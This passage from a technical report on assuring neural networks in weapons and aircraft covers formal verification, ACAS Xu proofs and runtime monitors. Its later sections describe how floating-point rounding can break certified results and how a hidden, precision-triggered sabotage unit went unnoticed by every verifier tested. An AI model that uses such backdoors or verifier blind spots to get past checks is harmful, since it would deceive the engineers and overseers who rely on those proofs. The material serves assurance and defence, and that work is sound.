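where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, f answers "civilian" for every image up to a flat boundary in the direction of the shift and gives other answers beyond it. The share of "civilian" answers then falls to one half exactly when the image has moved a distance R.

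Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from a sample. Suppose f classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "civilian". Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is about 0.62. In the 100 × 100 picture, this radius allows a change of about 1.6 brightness steps (out of 255) in every pixel at once, or about 157 steps in a single pixel. The same result on 100,000 copies would raise R only to 0.95.

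The certificate is therefore probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, 10,000 certified images could include about ten with a false certificate. The certificate also applies to g, not f, so the munition would have to run its recogniser on many noisy copies of every frame, and noisy images are harder to classify. However, the method only uses f's outputs, so it works on networks too large for any verifier.

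| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solving | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes |
| Bound propagation alone | Yes | No |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Only with a stated probability | No |

### What verifiers achieved in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (sets of related problems). In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools for 30 benchmarks. Each tool ran on a rented cloud computer of similar cost, with at most one graphics processor.

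α,β-CROWN came first. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in that track, which may have helped. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting, decided 1,551, so nearly half the problems were fairly easy.

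The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
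| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes on average |

A typical proof took about two seconds for ACAS Xu, while the original solver took between seconds and days. Typical proofs took around 20 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 20 to 40 seconds for TinyImageNet. Finding a counterexample usually took about one second. The photograph benchmarks are harder than a random sample because their designers removed images that a basic method could verify.

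These results go beyond the example that the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems uses to show that formal methods are feasible. The guidebook cites a 2018 result in which a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. VGG-16 in its standard layout has about 13.6 million ReLU units, over a thousand times as many, and its 138 million parameters put it in the range the guidebook gives for computer-vision models.

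Network size alone is a poor measure of progress, however. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most units stable, while others let all 150,528 change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers, a common design in newer recognisers, contain multiplications and other curved functions that straight lines fit less well than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark already uses transformers with fewer layers to make verification possible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

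### Accuracy and the size of the proven set

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained several such networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows three of the networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

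| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. An army is unlikely to accept a recogniser that is wrong 43% of the time just because a proof covers some of its correct answers. The wide network may be at least as robust as the narrower one, since its certified and undecided shares add up to slightly more, but the verifier left too many cases undecided to tell.

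Pixel changes also describe conditions in the field only crudely, since there a whole scene can get darker or the camera can move. One competition benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 problems. But the permitted movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a forward movement of 0.01 millimetres, which a munition flying at 30 metres per second covers in a third of a microsecond.

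Another approach puts a second network in front of the recogniser. This generator takes a few numbers, such as the direction and strength of a distortion, and produces the distorted picture. The verifier treats the two as one network and proves a property for a range of those numbers. In the 2026 competition, several tools decided all 72 problems of this kind, which involved slanted handwritten digits. For the munition, a generator might add rain of varying intensity to the picture. The proof would cover every picture the generator can make within the range, but real rain may look different from the generated rain.

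### Whether to trust the verifier

A sound method can still give wrong answers if the program that implements it has a bug. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool with a fault in how it reported counterexamples, gave 955 such answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one.

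False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers find out only if another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they caution that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten penalised answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

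Two of the benchmarks address this problem. The logic puzzles have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. Running a second verifier also helps and may decide cases that the first could not. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers strongly complemented each other, including in the 2022 competition.

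Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. A proof about the exact network therefore doesn't strictly apply to the network running on the munition's chip, and rounding errors are larger if the chip uses low-precision numbers to save power. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error. They can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lay slightly outside X, but they acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

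A longer-term aim of the competition is to make verifiers produce a written proof that a separate program can check. Developers at Stony Brook University created the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI programming assistant, and it decided 3,108 problems with no penalised answers. Even with that record, an assessor can't infer that its next answer will be right. With a written proof, the assessor would have to trust only the checking program, which can be much smaller and simpler than the verifier.

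## Formal verification in aircraft and weapon systems

Formal verification works best when a neural network has few inputs and engineers can write the requirement as inequalities. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, meets both conditions and has become one of the most popular test cases in the field.

### How a table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft need not turn. Its designers calculated a score for every advisory in 120 million situations. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous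 advisory.

The resulting table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers reduced its size by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this was too large for existing certified aircraft computers, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes.

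They trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Ordinary training gave accurate scores but often changed which advisory scored best. Where the table's best-scoring advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. A heavier penalty for errors that could change the best-scoring advisory raised this to 90–94%. The network also took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the team trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs in any given situation, which made the new version slightly faster than the table.

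In simulation, the first set of 45 networks had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Changes to the training data reduced the rate to 1.45, about the same as the table's. But Julian and colleagues noted that simulating millions of situations could not guarantee correct behaviour in all of them.

### Ten properties, and how long they took

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the solver of that name to check ten properties of these networks. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The times below are totals for all the networks checked and exclude runs that timed out.

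| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
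| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
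| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The 171 checks took about ten days of computing. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. By 2026, the leading verifier could decide all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the annual competition, typically in about two seconds each.

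The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real error, in which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 did not lead to a repair. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided this was acceptable. Property 2 was therefore a poor statement of what the designers wanted, which shows how easy it is to write the wrong requirement even when the inputs are as simple as distance and speed.

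### Why one correct decision is not enough

Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so they are closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, far less than the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. If the two are already at the same height, the turn therefore comes far too late. Property 3 does not establish whether the network would have ordered a turn much earlier.

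To show that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to follow the network and the aircraft together over time. This is closed-loop reachability. It starts with a set S₀ of possible situations and calculates all those that could follow one second later:

Sₖ₊₁ = {F(s, f(s)) for every s in Sₖ},

where f(s) is the network's command in situation s, and F gives the situation one second after that command. If none of the sets contains a collision, no encounter that starts in S₀ leads to one.

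Suppose a small network keeps the invented munition inside a permitted corridor. Let x be the munition's distance in metres to the right of the centre line. Each second, the network moves it 10 metres to the left or right. A verifier has proved that the network always chooses left when x is at least 5 and right when x is at most −5. In between, it may choose either. If x starts between −8 and 8, it will be between −15 and 15 after one second. From any point in that range, the next move keeps it there. The munition therefore never strays more than 15 metres from the centre line, however long it flies.

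The proof depends on the model of motion as well as on the network. If gusts can push the munition by up to 3 metres each second, the limit rises to 18 metres. If they can push it by up to 6 metres each second, the limit rises to 21 metres, and the proof no longer shows that the munition stays within a corridor that extends 20 metres on each side.

In realistic problems the sets soon take on complicated shapes, because each command sends part of the set in a different direction. Most tools therefore enclose them in simpler, larger shapes. The proof is valid if the enlarged sets contain no collision, but a collision found in them may be a false alarm.

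### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions. They divided all collision situations into about 1.27 million groups and traced each group back second by second, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have issued the required command. If no earlier situations remained, the group was unreachable. If the trace reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete path to a collision.

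They also rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each of them. The method works for networks of any size or design, but only if they have few inputs, which rules out networks that take images.

The analysis made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of simulated collisions, so a system can score well even if it causes some collisions.

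Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof holds only for the version with rounded inputs, and even the lowest of these speeds, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision with the original networks. These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence against later versions of ACAS Xu.

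Random simulation would have been misleading about the speeds at which collisions could occur. In 150 million random encounters at constant height, every collision involved an aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

An earlier team had analysed Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of the system, by tracing situations forwards in time. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, that proof took 227 processor-hours. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran needed about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours, even though their networks were larger. The forward method has the advantage that it can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots.

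### The missing specification for images

An engineer can write "an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" as two inequalities on one input, but nobody can write a comparable formula for "an image of a military vehicle". Such a formula would have to classify any grid of pixels as showing a military vehicle or not, and developers train a network to do this because they can't write the formula.

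Proofs about image recognisers cover only small changes to a known image. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel may be too large a change, because a pixel on the edge of a dark truck can go from dark to bright. Faster solvers don't remove the need to specify which images a proof should cover. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognisers, but its users still have to specify those images.

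The standard robustness property also requires only that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly, not that it be correct. A recogniser that labels a photograph of a civilian truck "military", and does so for every small change to the photograph, is robust at that image.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which requires that whenever any two inputs differ by at most δ, no output score differs by more than ε. To check this, the solver has to analyse two copies of the network over the whole input range, which the team managed only for small networks. Such a proof would establish a limit on how abruptly the scores can change, but it would not show that the scores are right.

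### Attempts to go further

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to find ways of assuring vehicles with learned components, through proof before use and monitoring during use. Boeing contributed an experimental neural network called TaxiNet. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing, so that a controller can steer the aircraft.

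In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues searched a flight simulator for conditions in which this system failed, and some of them sent the aircraft off the runway. Retraining removed several failures. In 2021 a Stanford team led by Sydney Katz proved that a small version of the network would keep the aircraft on the runway and move it towards the centre. The team used a generator, as in the competition's slanted-digit problems, to draw a runway picture for any given position and heading. This left few enough inputs for closed-loop reachability analysis. However, the pictures measured only 8 × 16 pixels, and the guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

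In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed TaxiNet by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network's estimates had been wrong on a set of test images. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the runway. This method avoids having to define the set of all runway images. The result is statistical and holds only if the error rates in use match those in the test.

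Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint study of formal methods in 2023, using the example of a network that estimates the remaining working life of a mechanical bearing. They examined whether small disturbances in the data change the estimate only slightly, and whether the estimate falls as signs of wear increase. The study shows how a regulator might use proofs as part of the evidence for a learned component. But engineers could write these requirements because they know what the measurements mean, so the study does not solve the problem of writing requirements for networks that process images.

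Published proofs about learned components in a weapon's guidance, control or target recognition are hard to find, though some military results may be classified. Research offices of the US Air Force and Navy helped fund Bak and Tran's work, but it concerned collision avoidance.

Guidance looks more promising for formal verification than recognition, since a guidance network may take only a few numbers as input, such as a target's bearing and closing speed. However, a proof can't assume that the target will fly straight. Bak and Tran acknowledge that ACAS Xu can't guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that manoeuvres to hit it, and for similar reasons no missile can guarantee a hit on a sufficiently agile target. A requirement that the missile stay inside a corridor is more realistic, because the missile could meet it whatever the target does. This also resembles the requirement in Directive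 3000.09 that a weapon complete its engagement within the area the commander intended.

### From the proof to the weapon's chip

The rounding errors that most proofs ignore can change a result completely. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 when the chip works from left to right. The format can't represent 16,777,217, so the chip rounds it down to 16,777,216. If the chip subtracts first, the answer is 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for AI chips, 256 + 1 − 256 also comes to 0 when calculated from left to right.

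Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to break certified results. They dimmed an image until a verifier could only just certify it, then found the image within the certified set that came closest to misclassification. They made tiny random changes to that image, staying within the set, to look for a version that the software misclassified. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases on the one implementation that used a faster method of calculation with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of 256 on the other four.

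The attack works only on images at the edge of what the verifier can certify, so most certified images are probably safer than these figures suggest. Jia and Rinard warn that proving a property with an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, since a network can magnify small errors by any amount. They suggest restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps that are coarse enough for rounding to remove any error.

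Even if a verifier allows for its own rounding errors, its results may not hold for the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. They hid a unit in a handwritten-digit classifier that computes a sum whose result depends on numerical precision, and that result switched the network between normal and sabotaged behaviour. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. The behaviour of a second sabotaged network depended on the order of the additions. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

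All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed the sabotage that depended on numerical precision. They also missed the hardest version of the sabotage that depended on the order of operations, although none of the eight computing set-ups tried triggered it. An honest developer's network would not contain such a switch. For an army, the danger is that a supplier or intruder plants one that stays dormant on the verifier's computer and acts on the weapon's chip. Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier will have to account for the target hardware's precision, rounding and order of operations. That requirement favours simple chips that always calculate in the same order.

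A proof also becomes out of date when engineers compress a network to fit a small chip, because compression changes the weights. *MUC-G4* (2025) proposes incremental verification for compressed networks and uses ACAS Xu as one of its test cases.

Checking the program code would cover rounding and other details of the implementation. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. General verifiers have improved over the years, but specialised network verifiers can handle networks with more than a million units. An assessor can currently get a proof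 about either a large idealised network or a small piece of real code. Manino and colleagues note that number-conversion errors in conventional software have destroyed a $370 million rocket and led to soldiers' deaths when an air-defence missile failed.

### The Pentagon's view

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing that can, where they apply, give more confidence in a conclusion than testing can. It also suggests using them on the ordinary programs that prepare the data and train the network, whose requirements are easier to state. Testers who use formal methods themselves need substantial expertise, and those who only review a developer's proof must know enough to judge whether the developer applied the method properly.

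Physical tests can also check a proof's assumptions. The proof that the munition stays within 18 metres of its centre line assumes that gusts push it no more than 3 metres per second, and the test team would have to measure the gusts' effect in flight.

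## Runtime assurance: verifying a monitor when the learned part cannot be verified

If developers prove that a munition's guidance network keeps the munition in its flight corridor, that proof no longer applies once they retrain the network. Runtime assurance leaves the network unverified and checks its commands in flight. A separately verified monitor lets safe commands through and replaces any that would lead the munition to breach a limit.

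### The Simplex design

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the standard version, called Simplex. A primary controller, here the neural network, proposes an action. A monitor predicts the situation that the action would lead to. A backup controller, usually much simpler, always has a safe manoeuvre ready. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) condenses the switching rule into one formula, which in words is:

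action taken = the proposed action, if the predicted next situation is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup action.

The safe set contains only situations from which the backup can still prevent a breach of the limit, so it is smaller than the set of situations that obey the limit now. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit the wall yet, but nothing can stop it in time.

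Suppose the munition is heading for the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second, and turning can reduce that speed by up to 5 metres per second each second. At a speed v towards the edge, it needs v² / 10 metres to stop approaching, or 40 metres in this case. The network's proposed commands would keep it on course, and the monitor checks once a second.

| Distance to edge | Distance after another second on course | Distance needed | Command used |
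|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 80 m | 40 m | Network's |
| 80 m | 60 m | 40 m | Network's |
| 60 m | 40 m | 40 m | Network's |
| 40 m | 20 m | 40 m | Backup's (turn away) |

The backup turn takes four seconds and uses up exactly the last 40 metres.

If the munition starts in the safe set, then at each step any command that passes the check keeps it there, and so does the backup. The munition therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the network proposes, even if its outputs are random. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the verification of the monitor, which no other method described so far allows.

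Engineers may be unable to write down the safe set for a complicated vehicle. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted situation and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a circular holding pattern. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. In this version, even the backup can be a neural network, because the monitor checks every path before the vehicle relies on it.

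### Control barrier functions

Simplex intervenes abruptly, and near the edge it may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the situation x that is zero or more throughout the safe set and negative outside it. If the situation changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

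∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, more slowly near the boundary, and not at all on it. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the network's proposal.

For the munition at distance d from the edge, h = d − v² / 10. Let u be its acceleration towards the edge, between −5 and 5, and let α(h) = 0.5h. While the munition is approaching the edge, the inequality becomes

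u ≤ 5 × (0.5h / v − 1).

At 20 metres per second and 80 metres from the edge, h is 40 and the limit on u is zero, so the munition may hold its speed but not increase it. At 60 metres and the same speed, it would have to decelerate at 2.5 m/s², half its maximum. At 40 metres it would need the full turn. The correction starts earlier and is gentler than under Simplex.

The filter works only if some command within the vehicle's limits always satisfies the inequality. In this example the full turn always does, but for a real aircraft the main difficulty is finding a suitable h. Hobbs and colleagues credit barrier filters with eliminating rapid switching, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching among the filters' problems, along with the computing needed to solve an optimisation in flight. The paper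 favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and little time to react.

### What the guarantee assumes

None of these arguments depends on the network being right, but the monitor does need an accurate position and, like the earlier corridor proof, a realistic model of motion. If gusts can push the munition 3 metres towards the edge each second, the monitor in the table would switch too late, and the munition could end up about 16 metres outside. Engineers can fix this by calculating the stopping distance for the worst gust. The switch must also work in time, so a fault in the network's software must not be able to block or delay the monitor.

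The guarantee covers only the limits somebody has listed, and those can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. If an aircraft were about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, it would avoid the ground but might cross the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

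### Flight evidence

The best-known precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16 fighters have carried since autumn 2014. The primary controller in this case is the human pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

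In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also switch it off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

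In a 1995 study aimed at avoiding false pull-ups, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% without defining it. If it means the system works 98 times out of 100 when needed, that would greatly help an unconscious pilot but would be poor reliability for a weapon with no other protection.

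Learned agents have since flown the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind test aircraft based on the F-16. The magazine FLYING reports that it took part in the first dogfight between an AI agent and a human pilot in real aircraft. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* (2026) places the fight over Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2023. In February 2026, according to Army Recognition, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent trained extensively in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A with a crew aboard.

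The VENOM programme has moved this work to standard F-16s with an added autonomy kit. Flights to check that the modified aircraft worked safely began in June 2026, and an agent took control in July, according to the US military news report *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (DVIDS, 2026). Ground tests and simulations had been under way since 2024. Aerospace America reports that on the first autonomous flight, the test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that the pilot changes between human and AI control with a switch, and that the kit left the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA did not give the number of flights, and La Nouvelle Tribune notes that no information has emerged on how long the agent flew or which manoeuvres it performed.

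In these flights, the pilot acted as both monitor and backup. It is unclear whether an automatic monitor such as Auto GCAS was also active, or how often pilots had to intervene. The flights are evidence that a learned agent can control a fighter with a pilot ready to take over. The munition has no pilot, so its monitor would have to work alone.

### Why target recognition is harder

The monitor can enforce the boundary of an area because the distance to it is measurable. No similar measurement distinguishes a civilian truck from a military vehicle, so to predict that an attack would hit a civilian truck, the monitor would have to identify the truck, which is the recogniser's task.

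A monitor can still limit the effects of the recogniser's mistakes by blocking any attack outside a permitted area or time window. This would help to meet the directive's requirement on where and when engagements take place. But the monitor could not prevent an attack on a civilian truck inside the area, and it would need reliable position data even when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems proposes a broader form of runtime assurance, in which a decision module chooses, for each input, between the ML model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in development, and whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output. Testers have to verify that the module can determine in real time when the model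 is dependable, that switching is quick and reliable, and that the alternative performs adequately when it takes over. The Department's autonomy guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

The first checks on the module's list test whether an input is familiar, not whether the answer is right. Some raise an alarm when the network's highest score is low, or when several separately trained networks disagree. Others, such as surprise adequacy, measure how far the network's internal values are from those of its training images. In the earlier toy network, the misclassified civilian truck had a surprise of 0.37 and the correctly classified armoured car 0.38. Any threshold low enough to stop the attack on the truck would therefore also stop the correct attack on the armoured car.

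### What an imperfect monitor does

Suppose the recogniser makes a wrong decision in 0.1% of 100,000 encounters. The monitor catches 90% of the wrong decisions but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct ones. Each alarm aborts the decision.

| | Aborted | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Recogniser right | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The monitor cuts failures from 100 to 10, but it aborts 22 correct decisions for every failure it stops. Only about 4% of its alarms are justified, so an operator who reviews them all may start to dismiss them.

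The tenfold improvement also depends on testers having measured the 90% catch rate on the recogniser's own failures. A detector that flags 99% of snow scenes may still miss most ambulances half hidden by smoke if it classes those scenes as ordinary. But failures are rare, and collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 encounters. Even if the monitor caught 90 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 82% to 95%.

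The false-alarm rate can also change. If the campaign moves to unfamiliar terrain, the monitor may abort far more than 2% of correct decisions. An enemy could also deliberately cause aborts, for example by painting strange patterns on its vehicles.

### When aborting is safe

Aborting is often a good fallback for the loitering munition, which can keep circling, request operator input or fly to a safe area. Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to seek further input or break off. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the munition was about to do. Aborting changes nothing if the munition was correctly going to leave a truck alone, but if it had correctly identified an armoured vehicle that was firing on friendly troops, some of them could die because of the delay.

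The munition loses this fallback partway through its attack. If it dives vertically from 300 metres at 60 metres per second and can pull out at about 2g (20 m/s²), it loses roughly 60² / 20 = 180 metres while pulling out, so it can abort only in the first two seconds. Its camera gets the closest view of the target after that, when an alarm comes too late to stop the attack.

In missile defence, there may be no safe way to abort, because holding fire saves the crew of a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile but lets a real missile through. Suppose 1,000 missiles approach a base, and a recogniser with the same error rate fails to identify one of them. Without a monitor, only that missile gets through. With the monitor from the table and a fallback of holding fire, about 20 missiles that the recogniser had correctly identified also get through, for a total of about 21.

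Here the fallback has to be another way of deciding whether to fire. An operator could take over but might have only seconds to decide, and the Pentagon guidebook tells testers to check for problems with attention, fatigue and response time. A conventional program could instead use radar measurements of speed and course, since a steep, very fast descent towards the base would rule out an airliner. The backup would receive about 21 of the 1,000 missiles and would have to engage about 96% of them just to match the result without a monitor. That may be difficult, because the missiles that trigger alarms could also be the hardest for the backup to identify.

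## How simulations, data and the whole body of evidence are accredited

Testers have to simulate an attack of 1,000 missiles on a base, because no test range can fire that many to see how a backup handles the 21 it has to judge. Somebody then has to decide whether to trust the simulator's results. In American practice, this decision is called accreditation, and it applies to one stated use at a time.

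### From a stated use to an official decision

The Department of Defense sets the general rules for accrediting simulations in Instruction 5000.61. Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds a procedure for simulations that replace live data in operational tests and in live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. Operational test agencies accredit the simulations used in operational tests, and the organisations that run live-fire tests accredit the simulations used in those.

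The accrediting body first writes a plan with acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. If it waited for the results, it might choose criteria that the simulator already met. Suppose the munition's testers want a simulator to predict how often the recogniser correctly labels a military vehicle in daylight, at heights from 200 to 1,000 metres. Their criterion is a prediction within 5 percentage points of the rate in flight, in dry weather and in rain.

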